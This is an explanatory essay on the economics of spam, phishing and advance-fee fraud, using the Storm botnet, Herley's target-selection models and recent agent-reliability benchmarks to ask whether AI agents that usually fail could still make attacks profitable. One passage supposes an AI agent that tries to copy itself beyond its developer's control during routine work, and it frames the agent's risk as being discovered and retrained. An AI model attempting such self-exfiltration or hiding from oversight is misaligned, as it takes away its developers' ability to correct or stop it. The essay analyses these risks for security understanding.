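# What the economics of spam and phishing say about AI agents that usually fail

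## What is a mass attack, and why compare AI agents to one?

In a mass attack, the attacker uses one cheap method on a very large number of people or computers, expecting nearly all of them to ignore or block it. Spam, phishing and advance-fee fraud are familiar examples. Security economists, who study what attackers and defenders stand to gain and lose, have worked out when such attacks are profitable even though almost every message fails. A similar question has come up about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents still often fail at hard tasks, but anyone with access to one can run it again.

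Spam is unsolicited bulk email. The first known example dates from 1978, when Gary Thuerk advertised a computer presentation to about 600 people on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Most spam still advertises something. A phishing message pretends to come from a bank, an employer or a delivery firm, and leads the recipient to a false website that collects passwords or card numbers, or to an attachment that installs malicious software. Spear-phishing is phishing written for one particular person, using facts about that person. In advance-fee fraud, such as the "Nigerian" letter, a supposed official or heir offers a share of a fortune in return for help in moving it. The sender then asks anyone who replies for a fee, and keeps asking for more until the victim stops paying.

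These frauds require work at different stages. A spammer has done most of it once the message goes out, while an advance-fee fraudster's work starts when people reply. The fraudster has to correspond with each of them, perhaps for weeks, and many will never pay.

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model receives a goal, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes or gives up. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a test of agents on software engineering, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 33 to 166 steps per run, depending on the model. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the same agent may take a different path on the same task the next time and get a different result.

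### Two opposed claims

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, comes close to arguing that AI agents that usually fail cannot do much harm. Lohn judged the AI of the time too error-prone to work fully autonomously or to help low-skilled attackers much. People had to guide it and review its important outputs, which limited how widely anyone could use it. This argument depends on labour, because if a person must check every attempt, the number of checks grows with the number of attempts.

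Herring's blog post *AI Attack Slop* counts 115 AI-driven attacks from the defending side. Of these, 98 were disrupted, 17 are still open, and none has led to a successful breach. Herring's explanation is that an attacker has to succeed at every step of an intrusion, so a defender needs to stop only one. If an intrusion has five steps and each works half the time, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

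The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. Lohn's paper also includes this argument, among eighteen about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and Lohn doesn't set out to defend or refute any of them. Attackers can repeat a campaign until it works and lose little when one fails, except that a failure may alert the defenders and reveal techniques or infrastructure, making later campaigns harder. Lohn adds that an attacker with a deadline may lose to a defender who merely causes delay, and that an intruder who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed again after every expulsion.

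Few authors explicitly compare AI agents to scams. *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that scams are viable at tiny success rates and argues that AI that works only a couple of percent of the time could still overwhelm the people who respond to attacks. Vauda comes close to the comparison in *Failure got cheap*, arguing that when costs collapse, choosing targets becomes a question of how many attempts to make. Neither works out the conditions under which the comparison holds. Finding them requires combining two separate literatures, the economics of spam and fraud and the measurement of AI agents.

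### When an attempt pays

The two claims can both be true because they concern different quantities. An *attempt* is one try at one target or task, whether a message or a run of an agent. The *success rate*, p, is the chance that one attempt yields what the attacker wants. The *cost per attempt*, C, is the total the attacker spends on computing, labour, follow-up and checking for one attempt. The *net gain*, G, is what a successful attempt yields minus the cost of that attempt.

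On average, then, an attempt brings in p times G and loses (1 − p) times C. It pays when

pG > (1 − p)C,

or, in another form, when G is more than (1 − p)/p times as large as C.

| Success rate | Net gain must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | C |
| 10% | 9 × C |
| 1% | 99 × C |
| 0.1% | 999 × C |

At a 1 percent success rate, each success has to cover the cost of 99 failures. If a failed run costs $2, a success must bring in more than $198 net. Emptying a single bank account could easily bring in that much. If each failure also takes half an hour of somebody's time, worth $15, the threshold rises to $1,683.

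The reassuring claim is based only on p, and the one-success argument relies on the assumption that C is small. At low success rates, halving the cost of an attempt helps the attacker about as much as doubling the success rate. An agent that usually fails but costs almost nothing can therefore be a better investment than a more successful one that needs supervision.

This makes Herring's tally less reassuring. If each attack independently had a 1 percent chance of success, 115 in a row would all fail nearly one time in three. So although the tally is good evidence that these attacks seldom worked, it is only weak evidence that they could not be profitable.

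The rule counts each failure as a loss of only C, but the attacker may lose much more if somebody notices the failure. It also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that p stays the same across attempts.

### How unreliable agents are

How often an agent fails depends heavily on its surroundings. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared models on pairs of tasks, one clean and one with hazards added. The five models that did best on the clean versions solved 92.9 percent of them, but only 46.3 percent of the hazardous ones. Targets worth attacking rarely offer clean conditions, so an attacker's success rate would probably be closer to the lower figure, and may be lower still where defenders are actively looking for attacks.

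An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time, which matters to anyone who plans to retry. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran every agent five times on each task in two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

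A task's outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and these scores are averaged over tasks. Five successes or five failures in five runs give a score of 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give only 0.04. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and predictability, rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency was among the parts that improved least.

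Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same team publishes its scores, lists accuracies from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and outcome consistencies from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen, largely because it fails the same tasks every time. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that an agent is competent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan draw their lesson for people who want to use agents legitimately. *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the work, argues that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time before its unreliability stopped mattering. They call their findings tentative and allow that high enough accuracy might eliminate the problem.

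An attacker doesn't need that standard and may even benefit from inconsistency. Suppose one agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, while another always solves the same 50 and no others. Both have the same accuracy, but given five runs at each task, the inconsistent agent will solve about 97 of them at least once, while the consistent one will still solve only 50. The inconsistent agent is much worse for a business that must rely on every answer, but much better for someone who can discard the failures, provided that successes are easy to tell from failures.

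Newer models still show a wide gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. In October 2026, Vrdoljak's team tested seven of them on 100 software tasks selected for their difficulty, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. Vrdoljak and colleagues observe that a user who can take several attempts and verify them would favour Opus, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra. The tasks were legitimate programming jobs and deliberately hard, so the results don't measure how often attacks succeed.

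### Many targets, or many tries at one

A spammer typically makes one attempt at each of many targets. An intruder who wants one particular company's files makes many attempts at the same target. The break-even rule applies to both, but repetition affects them differently.

If an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, against 100 different targets, one succeeds on average, sometimes two or three, and each success brings a separate gain. If all 100 are aimed at a single target, the chance of getting in at least once is 63 percent, and a second success usually adds little. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts, and it rises quickly with n. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) illustrates this with a twenty-sided die. The chance of rolling one chosen face is 5 percent on a single throw, but the chance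 of rolling it at least once in a hundred throws is 99.4 percent. Brooker complains that AI developers report the second kind of figure as if it described a useful system, when the system does its job one time in twenty. The complaint is fair for an ordinary user, who would have to read through a hundred answers. Whether it holds for an attacker depends on how much a hundred attempts cost.

The formula holds only for *independent attempts*, such as dice rolls, where one failure does not make the next more likely. An agent's attempts at the same task often aren't independent. Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 26.6 percent of its runs on the software tasks. If it had had that same chance on every run of every task, it would have fully solved about 79 of the 100 tasks at least once in five runs each. It actually solved 47. It never fully succeeded in five runs on the other 53, and quite possibly wouldn't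 have in fifty.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* also suggests that retrying makes up for bad luck but does little for an agent that lacks the ability to do a task. When hazards were added, each of the 13 models tested with four attempts per task lost more performance from tasks it could no longer solve on any attempt than from tasks it now solved only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 percent of tasks without hazards on a single attempt, but only 44 percent with hazards, even when the best of four attempts counted.

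Spreading the attempts over many targets partly solves this problem, because the agent will be able to compromise some targets even if it can never compromise others. It also makes it less likely that one defender sees all the failures. A large organisation is an intermediate case, because it has many employees to deceive but may have only one security team. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reports that the share of people who click on phishing messages had fallen from about 25 percent to about 3 percent. If employees decide independently, a sender who wants a 95 percent chance of at least one click needs 11 messages at the old rate and 99 at the new one. Each extra message also increases the chance that an employee alerts the security team.

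### People who use agents, and agents with aims of their own

The economics of spam apply readily to someone who uses AI agents to attack victims. The attacker gains money or something with a price, and pays the costs. Labour has been the main limit. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), there have been more vulnerabilities than attackers could exploit, which is why attackers select their targets, a choice that the security researcher Cormac Herley has modelled. Agents could ease this limit even if they can't carry out a whole attack. *Offense at Scale*, from the security company Irregular, argues that success rates on complete intrusions understate the change, because AI that speeds up the slowest steps already changes what an operation costs. In the rule, C falls even though the agent's own end-to-end success rate may still be close to zero.

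The other case is an agent that pursues a harmful aim nobody gave it. For example, an agent doing routine programming might try to copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control. Here the developer and its customers pay for the computing, and the attempts occur during ordinary work, so their number depends on how much people use the system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that even a very small failure rate leads to many failures over millions of uses. If one run in a million contained such an attempt, 50 million runs would contain about 50.

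Each of those would still have to succeed, and C is a poor measure of what such an agent loses when it fails. The loss that matters is being discovered, because the developer can then retrain or withdraw the model, which stops every copy at once. The gain has no market price either, so the inequality is more useful for reasoning about this case than for calculating in dollars. A spammer can also see the results of the whole campaign and change the message accordingly, while separate runs of an agent may share no memory and be unable to learn from one another's failures.

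## How can spam pay when almost every message fails?

Spam is an extreme case of the break-even rule, because so few messages succeed that each one has to cost almost nothing. For years nobody outside the trade had a good figure for the success rate. One of the few public examples was Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", whom the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about in 2003. According to ClickZ's *Spam Economics*, he sent 10 million emails advertising a herbal stimulant and made 36 sales, or one per 278,000 messages or so, earning $10 on each sale. He worked from home with cheap software and email accounts set up with stolen credit cards, so the $360 he earned still left a profit.

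Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues made the first large measurement in *Spamalytics* (2008). They couldn't expect spammers to share their financial records and didn't want to send spam themselves, so they altered spam that criminals were already sending.

### Inside the Storm botnet

A botnet is a network of infected computers that follow a criminal's orders without their owners' knowledge. In the Storm botnet, a few master servers issued instructions, and thousands of infected home and office computers, called workers, sent the spam. Proxies passed instructions to the workers and reports back to the servers. Storm automatically turned an infected machine into a proxy if other computers could reach it from the internet, so the researchers infected eight of their own machines and let Storm make them proxies. During the experiment, 75,869 workers connected to these proxies.

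Each order contained a message template, a list of addresses and the web links to insert. As orders passed through the eight proxies, the researchers' software replaced those links with links to the researchers' own websites. This didn't change who received spam or how much they received, but anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the criminals' site.

The researchers followed three campaigns in March and April 2008. One advertised an online pharmacy, mostly for "male-enhancement" drugs. The researchers' copy of the shop worked normally until the customer pressed the checkout button, which produced an error message. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale. The other two campaigns, Postcard and April Fool, were meant to spread Storm itself. Their messages told people that a friend had sent them an electronic postcard and that they needed to install a program to see it. The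 researchers substituted a program that only reported that someone had run it.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

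About three-quarters of the messages failed at once because the address didn't exist or the mail server refused them. Of the pharmacy messages that servers accepted, only about one in 7,900 led to a visit. Kanich and colleagues couldn't count the messages that reached an inbox, so they couldn't tell how many of the rest were caught by spam filters and how many were ignored by people. Their test accounts suggest that filters blocked many of them. Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let none through.

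The remaining visitors were unusually willing to act. One in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something, and about one in 12 visitors to the postcard site ran the program.

Defenders also noticed the senders quickly. Of the workers that reported deliveries, 81 percent appeared on a widely used blacklist of spam-sending computers. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Blacklisting made it harder for a worker to deliver mail, but the botnet lost little because the postcard-style campaigns could recruit, by Kanich and colleagues' estimate, between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

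The pharmacy result is based on only 28 sales, and chance could easily have made the number 20 or 40. Some customers might have had their cards declined, and others might have bought again. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Carmack's campaign, for example, had a success rate about 45 times higher.

### What a message could cost

The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, a little under $100 each. Spread over 347.6 million messages, the revenue was $7.86 per million. If sending a million messages cost more than that, the campaign lost money.

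Even this limit is too high, because spammers seldom kept the whole price. Many worked for an affiliate program, a business that runs the online shop, supplies the goods and pays the spammer a commission. A spammer on a 50% commission could afford at most about $3.93 per million messages.

The going price for spam delivery was just under $80 per million messages. At that price the campaign would have cost nearly $28,000, or about $990 per sale, and each sale brought the spammer less than $50. Advertisers who sent letters paid at least $250 per thousand, which is thousands of times more per message. But about 2 percent of recipients responded, so each response cost only around $12. Kanich and colleagues concluded that hiring somebody to send this spam would have made sense only at a twentieth of the price.

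Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers thought this was because the people selling the drugs also owned the botnet, and so paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm, which only its owners had reason to run, targeted almost exactly the same mix of email providers. Both also used addresses that Storm had copied from the hard drives of infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns did neither, which suggests that outside customers paid for those.

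The botnet's owners had costs too, but hardly any of them depended on how many messages went out, because other people had bought the computers and were paying for the electricity. *Spam*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, describes bots that each sent an average of 152 messages a minute while the computers' owners worked on spreadsheets or played games. Kanich and colleagues guessed that the real expense was two or three good programmers.

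The eight proxies handled roughly 1.5 percent of the Storm botnet's workers. Scaled up to the whole botnet, and to a year of sending every day at the rate of the campaign's 19 active days, the pharmacy campaign would have sent about 445 billion messages and taken in $3.5 million. The spammers' half would have come to $3.93 per million messages. If they paid three programmers a total of $300,000 a year, each million messages cost them 67 cents. A rival with the same three programmers and a botnet one-hundredth the size would have paid $67 per million and lost money on every campaign like this one. So for spam of this kind, the size of the operation mattered at least as much as how persuasive the message was.

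This explanation assumes that Storm's owners wouldn't have continued at a loss, which is plausible but unproven. People can stay in an unprofitable business for some time, and newcomers may replace those who give up. The arrangement also wasn't universal, since *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) reports that by 2011 botnet owners commonly rented their networks to spammers. Those customers must have paid less than $80 per million messages or sold much more per message than Storm did.

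The Postcard campaign shows that a success rate means little unless we also know what each success is worth. Its messages succeeded 47 times as often as the pharmacy's, but each success yielded only an infected computer. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a later article by Herley, gives a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries. At those prices, the campaign's 316 infections were worth between $32 and $57. That is at most 68 cents per million messages, less than a tenth of the pharmacy campaign's revenue per million. Machines in poorer countries sold for much less. The infections probably made sense for Storm's owners only because they could use the new machines to send more spam.

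### Attacks that reach everyone and attacks that need work

Storm could afford a success rate of one in 12.4 million because the next million messages cost its owners almost nothing. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, turned this property into a definition. Let C(N) be the total cost of attacking N people. An attack is *scalable* if

C(2N) < 2C(N),

so that doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost. In practice the cost often hardly changes. Once an attacker has the infrastructure, sending 10 million phishing emails costs about as much as sending 5 million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* notes in its account of Herley's talk. In a *per-target attack*, which Herley calls non-scalable, each target needs separate work, and twice as many targets cost twice as much.

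An attack's reward is the number of targets times the success rate times the average value taken from each victim, so doubling the number of targets doubles the reward. If a scalable attack makes any profit at all, the attacker therefore earns more by attacking more people. They have no reason to leave anyone out, because choosing targets would cost more than messaging everyone.

Herley compared the two kinds of attack using Storm's figures. Suppose that the pharmacy campaign just broke even, so that 350 million emails cost about $2,800. An attacker who spends one hour on each target, at the American minimum wage, can reach 386 people for the same money. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much, the per-target attacker must make up that factor through a higher success rate, more valuable victims or both:

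(ratio of success rates) × (ratio of values) ≥ ratio of targets reached.

A higher success rate is unlikely to be enough. If each victim is worth $100, as in the pharmacy campaign, 28 of the 386 targets, or about 7 percent, would have to pay. A skilled fraudster might manage that, but would earn no more than the minimum wage. Matching the Postcard campaign is impossible. At one success in 265,000, a spammer who sends 350 million messages infects about 1,300 computers, while the per-target attacker would infect only 386 if every attempt worked.

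Herley also used an experiment in which ordinary phishing emails fooled 16 percent of recipients and emails tailored to the recipient fooled 72 percent. Tailoring made the attack 4.5 times as successful, which is a small gain compared with a factor of 900,000. If tailoring multiplied Storm's sales by 4.5, it would be profitable only if it added no more than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each message. That is too little to pay for any human work, so Herley concluded that scalable attacks must be entirely automated.

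Competition also hurts attackers who work on one target at a time. Scalable attacks are easy to copy, and as more criminals use them, the supply of stolen passwords and infected computers grows and prices fall. A spammer can respond by sending more messages, but an attacker who spends an hour on each target earns less for the same work.

The remaining option for an attacker who works on each target individually is to find richer victims. Herley argued that this works only if value is *concentrated*, so that a few people are worth far more than the average, and *visible*, so that the attacker can tell who they are before doing the work. If everyone had $100 to steal, choosing carefully would gain nothing. If a spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people, the per-target attacker can still earn more by finding victims worth 1,000 times the average and succeeding more than 10 times as often.

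Wealth and fame are concentrated in a few people, who are fairly easy to identify. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 percent. That looks low, but the argument only requires a small share. For an attacker who must spend time on each person, everyone else is a poor target, however weak their passwords are. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker who knew the name could occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

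Herley's argument assumes the attacker wants to make a profit. Someone with a grudge, or a government after one particular person's files, may spend weeks on a target that would never be profitable for a thief. The argument also assumes that the hour of work stays as expensive as it is now. If it became nearly free, many people whom attackers now ignore would be worth attacking.

### The parts of spam that do not scale

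Sending messages is only the first step in a fraud, and some of the later steps are hard to automate. Whether the attack is profitable depends heavily on where in the process those steps come.

In Storm's pharmacy campaign, 10,522 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy. A web page handled all of them at almost no cost. If each visitor had needed an hour of someone's time at $7.25, the labour would have cost about $76,000, against sales of $2,732. Even one minute each would have used up nearly half the sales. Advance-fee fraud has this problem. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes the Nigerian letter as a scalable attack that becomes a per-target one as soon as people reply. Writing back adds labour to the cost of each attempt, and when few attempts succeed, that labour can easily cost more than the fraud brings in. Herley later modelled how this affects the choice of victims.

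Work needed only after a success reduces profit less than work needed for every message. Somebody has to pack and post the pills, but only for the 28 people who ordered. This lowers the net gain from each sale but adds nothing to the cost of the 347 million messages that failed. It can still limit how many successes an attacker can turn into money.

A thief with a stolen bank password can often order a transfer, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers when they discover them. To keep the money, the thief needs a *money mule*, a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method, such as Western Union. Many mules don't know that they are helping a thief. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them, so emptying more accounts requires recruiting more mules. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* identifies this recruitment,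 rather than password theft, as the limit on the business. A thief who stole twice as many passwords but found no more mules would gain almost nothing. The shortage of mules would also explain why stolen credentials reportedly sell for a fraction of a cent per dollar in the account.

Shops that advertise by spam need a bank that will accept card payments for them. To find out which banks did so, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced them to the shops behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders for drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The 76 orders for which they obtained payment details led to only 13 banks. Three of these handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

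Other parts of the business were easy to replace. A new web address could cost less than $1 and a new server about $30 a month. But a new merchant account, which lets a shop take card payments, required days or weeks of checks, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. Middlemen also offered accounts, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that could provide one in under five days. These firms also held back part of the shop's money in case of trouble. The researchers kept placing orders for four months. Many shops changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already identified.

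Unlike a money mule, one merchant account can serve thousands of customers, so its cost doesn't rise with every sale. But a spammer who loses the account can't use a program to get another, and earns nothing from sales until a new one is ready. This made payments an attractive target for defenders.

These obstacles help explain why spammers earn less than the volume of spam suggests. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. In the same article, Herley argues that sending spam must cost something, because otherwise spammers would have no reason to stop and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

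### What spam costs everyone else

Spammers pay for very little of what they use. Email providers buy filters and servers to handle unwanted messages, and recipients spend time deleting whatever gets through. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who used them took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that others lost.

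Both figures are rough. Other authors often put the cost at $50 billion, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* puts the revenue of all spammers at only tens of millions of dollars a year, perhaps because it leaves out the merchants' share. Using either figure would raise the ratio of cost to revenue. Adding costs from outside the United States would also raise it, since Rao and Reiley compared American losses with worldwide revenue.

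All of these numbers are old. Storm's 28 sales date from 2008, and the study of the banks dates from 2010. More recent figures count messages rather than sales. *Spam and Online Fraud* cites an estimate that 45.6 percent of all email is spam and reports that Facebook removed 730 million pieces of spam in three months of 2024. These totals show that people still think spam is worth sending, but they don't show what a message earns or costs today.

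The imbalance Rao and Reiley found matters for any attack that is cheap to repeat. Storm's owners had no reason to care what the 347 million failures cost the people who received or filtered them. An attack can be barely worth making and still do a great deal of damage, mostly through failed attempts.

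## Why must an attacker with few likely victims choose targets carefully?

Storm's owners had no reason to leave anyone off their mailing list, because an extra message cost them almost nothing. An advance-fee fraudster has reason to be selective, because each person who answers the first letter may take hours of correspondence, and most never send any money. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley calculated that when likely victims are rare, such an attacker earns most by pursuing very few people, even though that means ignoring most of those who would have paid.

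Herley treated the attacker's choice of targets as a classification problem, like a surgeon's decision to operate. Operating on a healthy patient is a false positive, and sending a sick patient home is a false negative. Security software makes such errors too. In 2010 a single false positive in McAfee's antivirus program sent millions of PCs into endless restarts. An *attacker's false positive* is a target who costs something to pursue and yields nothing, while a false negative is someone the attacker left alone who would have paid.

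### When it pays to pursue everyone

Suppose that a population of N people contains M *viable targets*, people who would yield a gain if attacked. The *victim density*, d, is M/N. In Herley's model, an attacker always makes a net gain G by pursuing a viable target and always loses the cost C by pursuing anyone else. A rich person isn't necessarily viable, since a thief who steals a millionaire's banking password but can't move the money irreversibly loses C. Viability also depends on the attack. A person who would never answer a letter about a lost fortune might still fall for a fake invoice.

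An attacker who pursues everyone gains G from dN people and loses C on the other (1 − d)N. That pays when

d > C/(G + C),

which is the familiar break-even rule with victim density in place of the success rate. If a failed correspondence costs $20 and only one person in 10,000 is viable, each victim has to bring in almost $200,000. Choosing people at random doesn't help, because it reduces successes and failures in the same proportion.

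### Choosing by score

An attacker who would lose money by pursuing everyone may still profit by pursuing only the best prospects. Herley assumed that the attacker scores each person on whatever is observable, such as address, job or past behaviour, and pursues everyone above a cutoff. Viable people tend to score higher than the rest, but the two groups' scores overlap.

In the main example, the scores of viable and non-viable people each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the viable average is 1.81 points higher. The paper prints 1.18, apparently by mistake, since only 1.81 reproduces its results. A random viable person outscores a random non-viable one 90 percent of the time, but that accuracy is much less useful when non-viable people outnumber viable ones by thousands to one.

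Let t be the share of viable targets whom the attacker pursues, and f the share of non-viable targets. The average profit is then

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C].

An *ROC curve* is a graph of t against f for every possible cutoff. At a very high cutoff, the attacker pursues almost nobody and is at the bottom left of the graph. Lowering the cutoff moves the attacker up and to the right, until both shares reach 100 percent at the top right. The curve starts out steep because the highest scores belong disproportionately to viable people, and it flattens as the attacker moves on to less promising people.

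To find the best cutoff, imagine lowering it slightly. This adds a few viable targets, worth d × G for each unit by which t rises, and some non-viable ones, costing (1 − d) × C for each unit by which f rises. The attacker should keep lowering the cutoff as long as the extra gain exceeds the extra cost, and stop where the two are equal. At that point, the slope of the curve is

((1 − d)/d) × (C/G).

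A low victim density or a small gain makes this number large, and the curve is that steep only near the bottom left. The formula also implies that the best point has a slope above 1 whenever pursuing everyone would lose money. On Herley's curve, the slope is exactly 1 where t is 81.8 percent and f is 18.2 percent. So unless pursuing everyone would at least break even, even an attacker who knows all the odds and has no competitors will leave at least 18 percent of the viable targets alone.

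### What happens as victims get rarer

Herley's worked example sets G at nine times C. At a density of 1 in 10, pursuing everyone exactly breaks even, and the best slope is 1. If C is $1, G is $9 and the population is a million, an attacker at that slope pursues 81,800 of the 100,000 viable targets, along with 164,000 people who yield nothing. The attacker makes about $572,000 by being selective, instead of breaking even.

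If the density falls to 1 in 100, the best slope rises to 11, and the attacker pursues only 34 percent of viable targets and 1.3 percent of the others. There are a tenth as many viable targets and the attacker pursues a smaller share of them, so the number of victims falls 24-fold and profit falls 32-fold. The attacker can't avoid this by being less selective, because pursuing the whole population would now lose $900,000.

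The same formulas show what happens at lower densities:

| Victim density | Best slope | Viable targets pursued | Others pursued | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 81,800 (81.8%) | 164,000 | $572,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 3,380 (34%) | 12,800 | $17,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 45 (4.5%) | 228 | $179 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.15 (0.15%) | 0.9 | $0.47 |

The second tenfold drop in density reduces the number of victims 75-fold, and the third reduces it about 300-fold. At a density of 1 in 10,000, the population still contains 100 people who would pay, but the attacker would have to search several such populations to find one person worth approaching.

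The decline steepens because of the shape of the bell curve. Each tenfold drop in density requires a slope about ten times as steep, which raises the cutoff by about 1.3 points. The first increase moves the cutoff through the middle of the viable group and excludes 59 percent of the viable people the attacker had been pursuing. The next two move it into the thin upper tail and exclude 87 percent and then 97 percent of those who remain.

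How quickly this happens depends on the classifier. Herley compared three, which ranked a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90, 95 and 99 percent of the time. Suppose G is 100 times C and one person in 100,000 is viable, so a country of 200 million contains 2,000 viable targets. The best strategy reaches about 4 of them with the weakest classifier, 70 with the middle one and 640 with the strongest, so even the strongest leaves two-thirds of them alone. (Herley's text gives 80 for the weakest, a number that fits the middle one.)

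The steepening doesn't hold for every possible attack. If some viable people had a mark that nobody else had, the attacker could pursue only those people at any density. The bell curves rule this out because they put some non-viable people at every score. Herley thought bell curves were a reasonable choice because viability often requires several things, such as having money, running vulnerable software and using a bank that allows irreversible transfers.

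Variety among victims has the same effect as rarity. Take the population in which 1 person in 100 is viable, and suppose the viable people fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different trick. The density for each trick is only 1 in 2,000, and the best strategy reaches about 2 percent of viable targets, compared with 34 percent if a single trick worked on all of them. Herley considered an extreme case in which everybody is vulnerable to one of 10,000 tricks. If G is 20 times C, an attacker with the weakest classifier would still victimise less than 1 percent of the population. This assumes that the attacker pays separately to try each trick on each person.

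### Learning to recognise victims

An attacker with rare victims needs an excellent classifier to find them, but needs examples of victims to build one. Herley called this a Catch-22. Good classifiers are easiest to build where victims are common and attackers need them least. Examples of non-viable people are easy to find, but Herley estimated that the best of the three classifiers might also need hundreds of viable ones. An attacker who pursued people at random would need about 10,000 attempts to find 100 victims at a density of 1 in 100, and about 10 million at a density of 1 in 100,000. Starting with the weakest classifier wouldn't solve the problem, since it finds about 4 victims in a country of 200 million.

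Guessing can turn an expected profit into a loss. Herley imagined an attacker who expects one person in 1,000 to be viable, a gain of 100 times the cost and the best classifier. In truth, one person in 10,000 is viable, the gain is 20 times the cost and the classifier is the weakest. Herley calculated that the attacker's gains would be almost 7,000 times smaller than expected. That figure understates the damage, because it assumes that the attacker uses the best cutoff for the true conditions. At $1 per attempt in a population of a million, an attacker who set the cutoff according to the mistaken beliefs would expect to make about $73,000, but would lose about $8,900 after pursuing more than 9,500 people to find 30 victims.

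Researchers who study fraud victims haven't found a reliable profile either. A literature review by Robinson and Edwards (2024), *Fraudsters target the elderly*, found studies that contradict one another about age, education, gender and even kindness. This is partly because many victims never report the fraud, so researchers can't always tell who paid, as the scammer can.

Herley also assumed that criminals keep their data to themselves, because every competitor reduces the return, but Robinson and Edwards cite evidence that scammers sometimes sell one another lists of people who have already lost money. A buyer can then offer to recover the money for a fee, which is a well-known second fraud. Viable targets are probably much more common on such a list than in the general population, so the buyer can profit without a good classifier. However, nobody has such a list to sell for a new kind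 of attack.

### How much a limited budget matters

Herley argued that an attacker looking for very rare victims might run out of money before finding one, even if a success were worth 1,000 or 10,000 times the cost of an attempt. In his example, the density of victims is 1 in 10,000, each failed attempt costs $20 and each success brings in $20,000, so the best slope is about 10. Herley took this to mean one victim for every 1,000 people pursued, which gives a 36.8 percent chance of finding no victims in 1,000 attempts. An attacker with only $10,000 would have about a 60 percent chance of spending it all before the first success.

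These odds are too pessimistic. One in 1,000 is the chance of success with the *last* person worth pursuing, whose score is right at the cutoff and from whom the attacker can expect only to break even. Everyone with a higher score is a better prospect. With Herley's weakest classifier, the best strategy pursues 35.8 percent of viable targets and 1.48 percent of the others. In a population of a million, that is about 36 viable people and 14,750 non-viable ones, or one victim in every 413 people pursued. The chance of finding nobody in 1,000 attempts is then

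(1 − 1/413)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8.9%,

and in 500 attempts it is about 30 percent. An attacker who started with the highest scores would do better still.

The average profit confirms the correction. Herley chose the cutoff to maximize the campaign's profit, but if the odds were about one in 1,000 throughout, the campaign would only break even. At odds of one in 413, 1,000 attempts earn about $28,000 on average.

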